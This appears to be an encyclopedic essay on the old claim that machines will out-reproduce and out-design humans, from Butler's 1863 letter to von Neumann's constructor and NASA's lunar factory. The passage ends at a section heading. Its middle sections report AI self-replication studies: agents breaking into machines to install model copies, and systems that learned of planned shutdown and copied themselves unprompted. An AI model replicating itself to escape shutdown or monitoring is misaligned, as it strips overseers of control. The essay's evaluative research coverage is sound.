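# Post-human futures and the claim that machines will out-reproduce and out-design humans

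## The claim, its vocabulary and its history

Many writers have argued that machines will one day multiply faster and design better than people, and so take over humanity's work and perhaps its place. The English author Samuel Butler published the idea in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Novelists, physicists, roboticists and computer scientists have returned to it since, some with dread and some with enthusiasm. It now appears mostly in debates about artificial intelligence, though most of its parts are older than the electronic computer.

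### Three claims in one

The argument consists of three claims, and each could be true while another is false. The reproduction claim is that machines will reproduce faster than humans. The design claim is that machines will be better designers than humans, above all of machines. The displacement claim, which writers infer from these advantages, is that machines will push humans out of work, out of power or out of existence.

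Reproducing faster or designing better than humans is not enough to displace them. Many bacteria double their numbers in under an hour and have not displaced humanity, and an engineer may design far better than her employer without taking over the firm. Reproduction also doesn't require any ability to design, since a simple computer virus copies itself but designs nothing. To get from either advantage to displacement, a writer needs further premises: that machines and people compete for the same scarce things (energy, land, paid work), that the machines can keep going without people, and that people cannot or will not stop them. Many of the works discussed below leave at least one of these premises unstated.

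A few terms recur in the literature, but not all authors use them the same way. The definitions below fit the argument best.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Post-human | Of a future in which the leading agents are no longer biological humans, whether they are machines or radically altered descendants of people | A world in which people are alive and comfortable while software makes every important decision |
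| Transhumanism | The view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits | Support for surgery that would let people live for a thousand years |
| Succession | The passing of control over the future from humans to machines, whether wanted or not | A government hands its decisions to a machine and can never take them back |
| Replicator | Anything that produces copies of itself which can produce copies in turn | A bacterium, but not a photocopier, whose copies copy nothing |
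| Lineage | A line of systems, each of which is a copy, a retrained version or a design of an earlier one | A program and the successive versions that engineers derive from it |
| Fitness | The average number of viable copies or descendants that a system leaves | People who raise 2.2 children per couple have a fitness of 1.1 each |
| Doubling time | The time a growing population or stock takes to double | Savings at 7 per cent a year double in about ten years |

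"Post-human" in this sense has little to do with the critical posthumanism of literary theory. Scholars in that field, such as Katherine Hayles, examine the stories people tell about humans and machines, and the idea of the human behind those stories, rather than forecast who will run the world.

Fitness is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on the length of a generation. If each generation lasts a time *g*, leaves *w* descendants per member (its fitness) and is then replaced by the next, the population doubles every *g* × ln 2 / ln *w*. People with a fitness of 1.1 and generations of 25 years double their numbers in about 180 years. Machines with the same fitness and generations of one month double theirs in about seven months, because each has as many offspring as a person but has them sooner. A population with a fitness below 1 shrinks, however short its generations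 are.

### Butler's dependent machines

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. The letter treated machines as a new kingdom of life with the lever as its common ancestor, and pointed to the machinery of the steamship *Great Eastern* to show how much faster this kingdom had developed than plants and animals had. Butler suggested that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He argued that usefulness to people played the same role among machines as natural selection (the spread of inherited traits that raise fitness, with nobody choosing them) plays among animals. He concluded that humans were making their own successors and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

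Butler reached this conclusion without claiming that machines could yet reproduce on their own or design anything. They were still "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species", and he joked that a fertile union between two steam engines was a long way off. People supplied all the ingenuity. He attributed the machines' supremacy to human dependence on them. More people every day spent their lives tending and developing machines, and he thought a society that could no longer give them up had already lost to them. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had begun.

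Butler thought the machines would also depend on people to feed them, mend them and produce their young, so he expected them to treat people kindly, as farmers treat their stock. He also thought that meat-eating had on balance made farm animals happier, which suggests he was not entirely serious. Later writers have formally tested his expectation of kind treatment.

Butler said the letter was the first part he wrote of what became his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a scholar writes a treatise against machines, and his main argument concerns rates of change. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years. Machines made their great strides in the last thousand, and the world may last another twenty million. The scholar fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, rather than any existing machine, and he sees no prospect of human powers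 advancing as fast. He would therefore destroy the more advanced machines while people still can.

In the novel, Butler also addresses the objection that machines do not breed. He grants them only "the germ of a true reproductive system", but observes that few living things produce their own kind directly. A butterfly, for example, lays an egg that must become a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a review of the early literature, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin explain that Butler also shifted reproduction from the single machine to the group. Plants need bees to pollinate them, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. By the same reasoning, a lathe does not have to make another lathe, as long as machines collectively make machines. This condition is much weaker than requiring each machine to copy itself, and much closer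 to how factories work. People supply the motive, because they profit from making machines that "breed" better.

Butler's observation about how fast machines were improving was fair, but human engineers made all of those improvements. It is therefore evidence of how fast people can improve machines, and it leaves open whether machines could improve themselves. He was also writing satire, and *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book on the subject, describes a continuing dispute over whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. He took a different position in a second letter to the same newspaper, *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), which describes machines as extra limbs of the human body that make their owners more capable.

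### From Marshall to the magazine writers

Taylor and Dorin trace how other writers supplied what Butler had left out. Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described an imaginary machine whose brain consisted of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turned together, the band between them tightened, so the machine learned by association. Marshall then supposed that the machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best at finding fuel would keep running longest, so the machines would evolve by natural selection, without human breeders. But Marshall was using the machine to ask how much of the mind is mechanical, and his paper was not published until 1994.

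George Eliot described displacement in economic terms in an essay-chapter of 1879. Her narrator expects self-repairing, self-reproducing machines to take the jobs of the less skilled and later those of the most intellectual, and worries that these successors will be unconscious, leaving a planet full of intricate activity that no one experiences. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, robots besiege their makers but cannot produce more of their kind without a secret formula, which is the humans' only bargaining chip. Among the early authors in the review, only Čapek gives serious attention to controlling machine reproduction; Butler and Bernal thought that control would probably mean giving up technology altogether.

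Machines that design their own offspring first appeared in the pulp magazines, in S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) and John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932). In both stories, self-design speeds up machine evolution. By 1932, all three parts of the argument had appeared in fiction. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and warn that there may be earlier examples in other languages.

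### Bernal's altered humans

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined a post-human future of people who have rebuilt themselves, with hardly any independent machines. Like Butler, he started from rates of change. People change their surroundings far faster than evolution changes their bodies, so the body eventually limits what they can do. Bernal reckoned that a civilised worker's limbs take nine-tenths of the energy in food but contribute little to the mental activity by which the worker increasingly lives.

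His remedy was surgery. After 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, which he called larval, a person would undergo an operation and re-education and emerge as a brain in a short, rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestion. Sense organs and limbs would be attachments that the person could swap to suit the task. Such a brain might last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. Brains linked electrically would form compound minds that outlive their members, because new brains would replace the dying ones and memories would pass into a common stock. Synthetic parts would eventually replace the organic cells too.

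Bernal called the surgical story a fable, but he gave the general scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of happening, and he set no date. To support those odds, he argued that once everyone has enough, most people will be content to enjoy it, while scientists and those who think like them, about a tenth of the population, will go on to transform themselves. He saw two obstacles, both of which he expected to weaken with time. Science needs recruits and technical help from the whole of society, and scientists feel that they belong to humanity and would be shocked at the thought of leaving it behind. His argument doesn't show how fast these obstacles would weaken, or why an even chance is a better guess than one in ten.

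He did not claim that machines would out-reproduce or out-design humans. The colonies that reproduce in his book are human settlements in space, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. They build further colonies, which compete for sunlight and for the matter of asteroids. He thought artificial life would remain an aid to human activity, and that people would let it evolve freely only in experiments. He did describe how altered humans might displace the rest. They might find themselves "obliged in self-defense" to reduce the others' numbers, or they might move into space and leave the Earth to the old humanity as a human zoo, too well managed for its inhabitants to notice.

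### Moravec, Farmer and Belin, and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, returned the focus to machines. *Mind Children* (1988) asserted all three parts of the argument and described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, in whom people could take a parent's pride. Moravec argued that a growing share of what each generation passes on travels outside the genes, in culture and in machines, but still needs human bodies to carry it forward. He expected that need to end once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture would then evolve from one generation of machines to the next, and human genes would have lost the race. Moravec borrowed the model from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began with crystals and that organic molecules later took over from them.

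He based his dates on the growth of computing power, which he compared with an estimate of what the brain computes. His comparison of machines with children recasts displacement as inheritance, which may make the prospect more welcome without making it more likely.

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta d'A. Belin took their case from biology. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, an essay that appeared in a book in 1991, predicted that a new class of organisms was likely to emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones, and these would then reproduce and evolve into something else. That a machine can in principle copy itself was no longer in doubt, since the mathematician John von Neumann had shown it in the late 1940s. Farmer and Belin asked what more it would take for an artificial thing to be alive. They proposed eight marks of life:

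- a pattern that persists while its material changes
- self-reproduction, in the organism or in a related one
- a stored description of itself
- a metabolism, its own or a host's
- a working interaction with its environment
- parts that depend on one another
- stability under small disturbances
- the ability to evolve, which belongs to the lineage and not to the individual

The computer viruses of the day met most of these. They fell short on stability and evolution, because a random change to a virus's code almost always broke it and new strains came from human programmers. Farmer and Belin thought it likely that someone would eventually create a virus that could evolve robustly. In the autumn of 1988, a virus had already spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and brought computing to a standstill at many major universities and national laboratories.

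Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve quickly because such organisms would combine reproduction with design. Darwinian evolution has to wait for useful accidents, but an artificial organism would have at least partial conscious control over its own reproduction, so it could build what it had learned into its offspring. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and it plays little part in the evolution of ordinary organisms. Farmer and Belin concluded that it would make evolution extremely rapid. They were less definite about whether machines would displace humans. They thought the effect on humanity could exceed that of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons, but that it could turn out to be a disaster or a thing of beauty, and that people should act early to shape it.

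Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his argument almost entirely on design. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. He argued that natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it, while humans can run the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would accelerate progress again. Since progress includes making better minds, each round would shorten the next, a process that the statistician I. J. Good had already named an "intelligence explosion". Vinge used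 "the Singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop working, and "the Post-Human era" for the time after it.

On this account, machines displace humans because they are more intelligent, and how many copies they make of themselves hardly matters. Competition among people stops anyone from preventing this. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a law against it merely ensures that somebody else develops it first. Vinge considered both physical extinction and a world in which minds equal to human ones survive as components of larger systems, with some of these minds doing only signal processing.

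Vinge acknowledged that he had "only analogies", chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals, for what happens in the weeks after the Singularity. He tied the earlier part of his account to hardware progress, which people can observe, so at least part of the design claim can be tested. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence shared Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than is generally believed, which could have left the machines of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge expected that, if the minority was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

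### Replacement, merger and coexistence

These authors disagree about what happens to people, and several contradict themselves. Taylor and Dorin's survey includes takeover by machines, technological enhancement of human bodies, and cooperation between humans and machines. Three outcomes should be distinguished. Under replacement, machines take the place of humans, who die out or survive without influence. Under merger, people take machinery into their bodies and minds until there is no clear line between human and machine. Under coexistence, humans and machines remain separate kinds, whether on good or bad terms.

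In 1863 Butler predicted coexistence under the rule of machines, and two years later he predicted something close to merger. Bernal imagined merger for a tenth of humanity and either replacement or coexistence for the rest. Vinge feared replacement, and he also recommended research on what he called intelligence amplification, in which people and computers work as one system. His examples included chess tournaments open to human-computer teams. In Campbell's *The Last Evolution*, people and machines live together peacefully until invaders from another solar system attack. The machines win and are the only species left on Earth, though they never competed with humans.

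Each outcome depends on a different condition. Replacement by competition requires machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves without human help, which Butler denied that the machines he described could do. Coexistence lasts only if the stronger party needs the weaker one or has some other reason to leave it alone. Merger requires that people can alter brains and bodies quickly enough to keep up with the machines, and Bernal simply assumed that surgery would make this possible.

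Succession can occur under any of the three. Butler's domesticated humans are healthy, numerous and well looked after, but they make no decisions. Merger is harder to classify. Bernal wrote that the new life would keep "none of the substance and all the spirit" of the old, and that the original human line would dwindle until it survived, if at all, as a curious relic. Readers will call this merger if they think the spirit was what mattered, and replacement if they were attached to the people.

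## How software copies itself, and what limits the number of copies

The reproduction claim is easiest to examine in software, because any computer can copy a file. Butler, writing about machines such as lathes, had to argue that a lathe need not make another lathe to count as reproducing. The AI systems in this debate are mostly language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers also connect these models to tools so that the text can operate a computer, and they call a model used this way an agent. Training sets the values of a model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers stored in a file. Anyone with that file, some supporting software and enough chips can run the model.

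### A cheap file and expensive chips

A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills a 200-gigabyte file, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in under three minutes. If training the model took a large data centre 100 days and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, copying the file reproduces the result without repeating that work. People cannot copy what they have learned in this way, so every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

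A file on a disk does no work, however. To generate one token, a computer performs roughly two operations for each parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ in this case. An instance (one running session of the model, busy with its own task) that produces 50 tokens a second therefore needs 10¹³ operations every second for as long as it runs. The training hardware gives an idea of how many instances that allows:

- Training speed: 10²⁶ operations ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
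- Instances: 1.2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 1.2 million

The hardware that trained one model could run about a million instances of it at once, before efficiency losses. Those losses are large because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights and the contents of each session from memory instead of calculating. If the chips ran at only a tenth of their training speed, the same hardware would run about 120,000 instances. It could run more instances of a smaller model.

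Electricity also limits the number of copies. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the example needs about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. Each instance then uses 35 watts, or 350 watts with the tenfold loss, compared with about 100 watts for a human body.

If every copy could copy itself in three minutes, one copy would become a million in about an hour, after twenty doublings. By then the available chips would be full, and the number of running instances would grow only as fast as people added chips and power or found ways to generate a token with fewer operations. Wages also depend more on the cost of running an instance than on the cost of copying it, because an employer pays for every hour the instance works. The number of files is a poor measure of the number of running instances, since operators usually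 load the weights once and serve many instances from them.

Companies have reported fleets much smaller than the million in the example. In September 2026, OpenAI was reported to have about 10,000 agents working on a single mathematics problem, and Anthropic about 30,000 on its main internal platform, which are about 1 and 3 per cent of that number. The comparison is loose, because an agent may spend much of its time waiting for a tool to finish, and neither figure includes the instances that serve paying customers. The two companies also chose how many agents to run for this work, and their hardware might have supported many more.

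### Exact copies and imperfect ones

A language model could reproduce in ways other than copying its file. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, who works on artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, compared several modes of reproduction and examined whether each could produce a lineage that evolves. Darwinian evolution requires reproduction, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in how many offspring the variants leave. Hintze ran experiments on three of the modes below, relied on other researchers' results for exact copying, and did not test the last mode.

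| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of one copy | Could the lineage evolve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The whole weight file | None | A file transfer | No |
| Retraining from a genome | A short program | Errors in reciting the program | Training a tiny network | Yes, towards narrow skills |
| Mutated weights | Slightly altered weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Barely: lineages died out, froze or stalled |
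| Teaching | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in reciting the program | Days on one graphics chip, even for a small model | Not at a realistic cost today |
| Copying and further training | The weights and a body of text | Changes to the text | One further round of training | Unknown |

In the retraining experiments, the genome was a short program that built a small network and trained it on the program's own text until the network could output that text when prompted. The output became the next genome. Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine also used a description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. A sealed environment ran each program and supplied the computing power, much as a host cell supplies a virus with machinery. Networks occasionally made errors when outputting the text, and these errors were the mutations.

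The simplest ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes and a network of about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. All the others failed, because almost any random change breaks a computer program. When Hintze added comment lines, which the computer ignores, an error in one comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

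To see selection at work, he built a deliberately poor copier, with settings that a mutation could change slightly without breaking the program. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. One hundred such organisms then competed, each with the same amount of computation, and whatever an organism did not use for its own training went into producing offspring. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies, and every viable organism carried the same two mutations. An earlier trial had rewarded only speed of reproduction. A mutant that barely trained its network filled 99 of the 100 parent places, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later. For this reason, the definition of fitness counts only viable offspring.

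Other lineages adapted to whatever Hintze selected for. One learned a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones, reaching a perfect score after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics chip. Another cut the computation needed to make a copy more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing a component that it didn't need for copying. A third carried 100 facts that had no effect on its fitness, and after 300 steps it recalled only 84 of them correctly. Evolution of this kind produces small, specialised programs that lose whatever selection doesn't maintain.

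Retraining is practical only because these networks are tiny. A lineage could avoid it by copying its weights directly and altering a few at random. Hintze tried this with networks of 10,761 weights, in 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Their average score on the block-catching game rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent and stayed there. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes piled up faster than selection removed them. Twelve survived because a chance mutation in each had disabled the line of code that made the mutations, so every later offspring was identical to its parent. When Hintze gave such exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 new populations died out.

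Those twelve populations show why exact copying produces more copies but no evolution. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage that makes fewer of them leaves more working offspring. Living things can't reduce their mutation rate to zero, because accuracy takes resources and chance interferes, but software can. When a software lineage is copied without errors, every member is the same, so selection has no differences to act on within it. Selection could still act on differences that people had built into separate models.

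Software continues to evolve when it can't switch mutation off. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began with about half a million random programs of 32 bytes each, joined them in pairs and ran them. Programs that overwrote their partners with copies of themselves arose by chance and spread. Programs with more compact copying code later replaced them, which left room for code that solved mathematical tasks. The environment made the random changes, so no lineage could stop its own mutation.

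In Hintze's experiments, the only option left for a model of any real ability was teaching, in which a parent generates text and a new network learns from it. He used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest publicly available language models, with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, using around 10²³ operations. The offspring started from random weights and learned from 2 billion tokens of the parent's output, which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip (100 to 200 dollars) or three on a consumer graphics card. It recited the genome almost perfectly, but on standard benchmarks it kept only about a third of its parent's margin over random guessing. It lost most in the areas furthest from what the parent tended to write unprompted. Producing 100 better-trained offspring on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. Copying the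 same model's weight file takes seconds and produces an identical model.

Hintze also asked other models to write a working genome. Five of nine leading models managed it, as did two of seven open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but none of the smaller models he ran locally did. The smallest successful model had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model he used for teaching. A model small enough to teach with little computing power was therefore too weak to design its own replicator. He concludes that tiny models can evolve today, while large, capable ones are not on course to do so. The evidence is weakest for large models, because he taught one small model for one full generation and estimated the rest from fitted curves.

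The untested mode, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further, may matter more than the others. The model would pass on what it had learned, which is the Lamarckian inheritance that Farmer and Belin expected to make artificial evolution so fast. Descendants could also vary without any change to the weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, counts a model's instructions and supporting software as part of what it has to copy. If an agent edited its instructions before copying them, its descendants would behave differently despite having identical weights, so exact copying of weights does not by itself rule out evolution.

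### Tests of autonomous replication

Nearly all existing copies of software reproduce only as humans decide. Since 2023, governments and research groups have tested whether AI models could copy themselves without human permission. They have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

The British government's AI Security Institute uses RepliBench, a set of 20 simplified tasks that test skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and staying on a machine. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. The institute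 judged real-world success unlikely, because a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. Even with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, a model would complete the whole sequence only 13 per cent of the time. But a system that can keep trying without detection may not need a high success rate.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole process. A trial succeeded if the system, when instructed, created a separate running copy of itself with the same functions on a machine it could access. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. One with only about 14 billion parameters succeeded in 30 per cent. An earlier paper from the same Fudan University group, *Frontier AI systems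 have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), had reported success rates of 50 and 90 per cent for two models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found little risk in their own models, but Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies' tests had not drawn out the models' full abilities. However, the Fudan researchers provided the target machine and the means of access, so their systems skipped much of what RepliBench tests.

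Palisade's researchers tested whether models could break into another computer in an isolated network and start a copy there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate rose from around 5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. However, Claude had no access to its own weights, so it installed an open-weight model, Qwen, instead. The score measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model. Claude would be reproducing only if it could obtain its own weight file, which its developer has strong reasons to guard. Pan and colleagues chose mostly open-weight models for a similar reason, since a "copy" that still sends its questions to the company's server stops when the company turns the server off.

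There is no agreed definition to settle what counts:

- *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete working replica on other machines, without human supervision.
- The UK AI Security Institute adds that nobody must have explicitly prompted the model to make the copy.
- *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* separates propensity (whether a system tries to replicate) from capability (whether it succeeds if it tries), and measures only capability.

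Requiring that nobody prompted the model would exclude most of the results above. The UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues, however, describe cases in which a system working on something else learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without an explicit instruction. They had designed the scenario to see whether this would happen, so the cases are evidence that such behaviour is possible but give little indication of how common it would be in ordinary use.

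A replicator also has to produce copies that can copy themselves. Pan and colleagues checked that the copy ran and answered a greeting, and argued that it could potentially replicate again. That is plausible for an identical system, but the next copy would need a new machine, and getting access to one is the hard part. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, rated the Fudan evidence for autonomous replication "weakly plausible" and took the RepliBench paper as weak evidence against it. The review notes that neither study shows a model replicating for long without help against realistic obstacles.

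Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. But on 12 October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from replicating on cheap, poorly secured devices connected to the internet. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the sequence. Some stronger models completed it in tests where Anthropic had removed some of the security. The company's date for autonomous replication, the end of 2026, assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate.

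### Conspicuous copies and computer worms

Large models are hard to hide. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, on the Palisade test. He thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would attract attention at once, and that even moderate monitoring would have made the results less alarming. Hintze also expects covert copies of a current large model to be easy to detect, though he says better hardware and algorithms may change this. Even an undetected copy needs chips to keep running, and chips that can run a large model are expensive and have owners who want to use them.

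Anthropic's warning partly addresses this objection, since a small model needs neither a data centre nor a conspicuous transfer. But small models currently fail to complete the replication sequence. The objection therefore holds as long as the smallest model that can replicate unaided is too large to hide. Small models are improving, so a security argument that relies on their present weakness needs regular checking.

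The philosopher Maarten Boudry draws a more general objection from the history of malicious software. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he describes computer viruses and worms as a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s. They copy themselves, many change form, and they have billions of machines to attack, yet they have not taken over the internet. He expects a feral AI to face the same permanent contest with a security industry that adapts to it. The internet survived the outbreak of 1988, which supports his view.

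The comparison with worms is limited because, as Farmer and Belin noted, new strains came from human programmers. Worms have therefore shown what happens when a replicator can't redesign itself. According to Anthropic, a language model could work out how to deal with an unfamiliar device, which ordinary malware can't do. But defenders can use language models too, and they can act openly and with the machine owners' cooperation. Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end* reports that some security experts doubted the scenario. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, thought that a system spread across many devices might have no single place where anyone could shut it down.

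The lack of an off switch makes a feral population hard to eliminate, but whether it grows depends on its fitness. Suppose a copy needs ten days on average to establish another one, even though the transfer takes only minutes. If defenders remove each copy after five days, it leaves an average of half a successor and the population shrinks. If they take twenty days, it leaves two and the population grows. Anthropic expects such systems to replicate slowly, which would give defenders more time to act. Nobody has published a measurement of how long an AI system outside a laboratory takes to establish a copy, or how long defenders take to remove one, so the nearest available evidence is the record of computer worms, which favours the defenders.

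A feral population that did grow would face the same limit as the companies' fleets, which is the number of chips in the world. It could take over processors, including those in data centres, which Anthropic mentions as a possible target, but this wouldn't produce any new ones. Until machines can manufacture chips without people, even the most successful software replicator can only compete for a share of the chips people have built.

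## Machines that build machines

A factory that could make every part of itself, including its chips, would free software from its dependence on human chipmakers. Nobody has built one. John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in the late 1940s. His design took parts, energy and protection against errors for granted, and the remaining problems are how to provide them.

### Von Neumann's constructor

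A machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it must also include a description of itself, and so on forever. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, lists this infinite regress among the usual objections to self-copying machines. Another objection is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can make an assembly line.

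Von Neumann's design answers both objections. It has four components:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which runs the other two in order
- a tape holding a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The machine uses the tape twice. First, the constructor follows its instructions to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Then the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

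The tape describes the machinery but not itself, which avoids the regress, and the copier gives the new machine its own tape. Living cells do much the same when they read their DNA to make proteins and copy it before dividing, although von Neumann described the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The design also answers the second objection, because what the constructor can build depends on the tape, and a longer tape can describe a machine more complicated than its parent. If someone adds the description of an extra device to the tape, the offspring will have that device and pass it on.

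Von Neumann developed two versions of his self-reproducing machine. In the informal one, a machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its instruction tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right ones together. The rigorous version is a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, which change according to their own state and those of their four neighbours. The constructor extends an arm into an empty region and writes its offspring there cell by cell. Von Neumann proved that this works, but only for patterns on a grid. Freitas and Gilbreath observe that everything the grid machine can build is a device for processing information.

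The informal version is closer to a real factory, but its parts are supplied ready-made. How much this simplifies the problem depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. Reproduction is much harder for a factory that starts from ore, whereas von Neumann's parts needed no mine, smelter or power station. The grid version was highly vulnerable to errors. Von Neumann planned a probabilistic model that would probably have dealt with them, but he is not known to have completed any work on it before he died.

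### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara tried to supply what von Neumann had left out. It designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and expand into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract metals and other materials. A fabrication plant would cast and cut these into parts, which robots would use to extend the factory. Freitas and Zachary (1981) presented the same design at a conference on space manufacturing.

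| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 | Separates soil into usable materials |
| Solar canopy | 22 | Supplies electricity |
| Paving robots | 12 | Melt soil into a floor with focused sunlight |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6.1–7.2 | Puts parts together and moves them |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Dig, haul, grade and fill |
| Central computer | 2.2 | Coordinates the factory |
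| Navigation beacons | 1 | Help the robots find their way |
| Fabrication plant | 0.1–20.4 | Casts and machines parts |
| Total | 63–146 | |

The ranges show how preliminary the design was. Its estimated power requirement ranges from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because of uncertainty about the chemical plant. The lower total mass excludes three tonnes of equipment for making electronics, which the study lists in brackets. Freitas and Gilbreath call the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates.

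The team assumed that the factory would have a mass of 100 tonnes and would reproduce that mass in one year, then estimated what equipment it would need to do so. The study is therefore weak evidence that a factory can copy itself in a year, though writers still cite it for its growth figures.

The growth figures follow from simple arithmetic. After *t* doublings, a 100-tonne seed has grown to 100 × 2<sup>*t*</sup> tonnes. It reaches a million tonnes when 2<sup>*t*</sup> = 10,000, which takes 13.3 doublings, or 13.3 years at one doubling a year. An earlier NASA working group used a similar task to show why replication matters. It calculated that 100 tonnes of machinery that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field.

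Freitas and Gilbreath give a more striking figure, an output of a million tonnes a year after only ten years. This assumes that all the existing factories cooperate on each new one, so that *N* of them finish the next in 1/*N* of a year. Each new factory then starts work at once, and the population doubles about every eight months. If every factory works alone on its own copy, output after ten years is only 51,200 tonnes a year. The ten years are also working years, each equal to two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the lunar night. Even the cooperating factories therefore need 20 calendar years to reach a million tonnes a year.

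### Closure and the last few per cent

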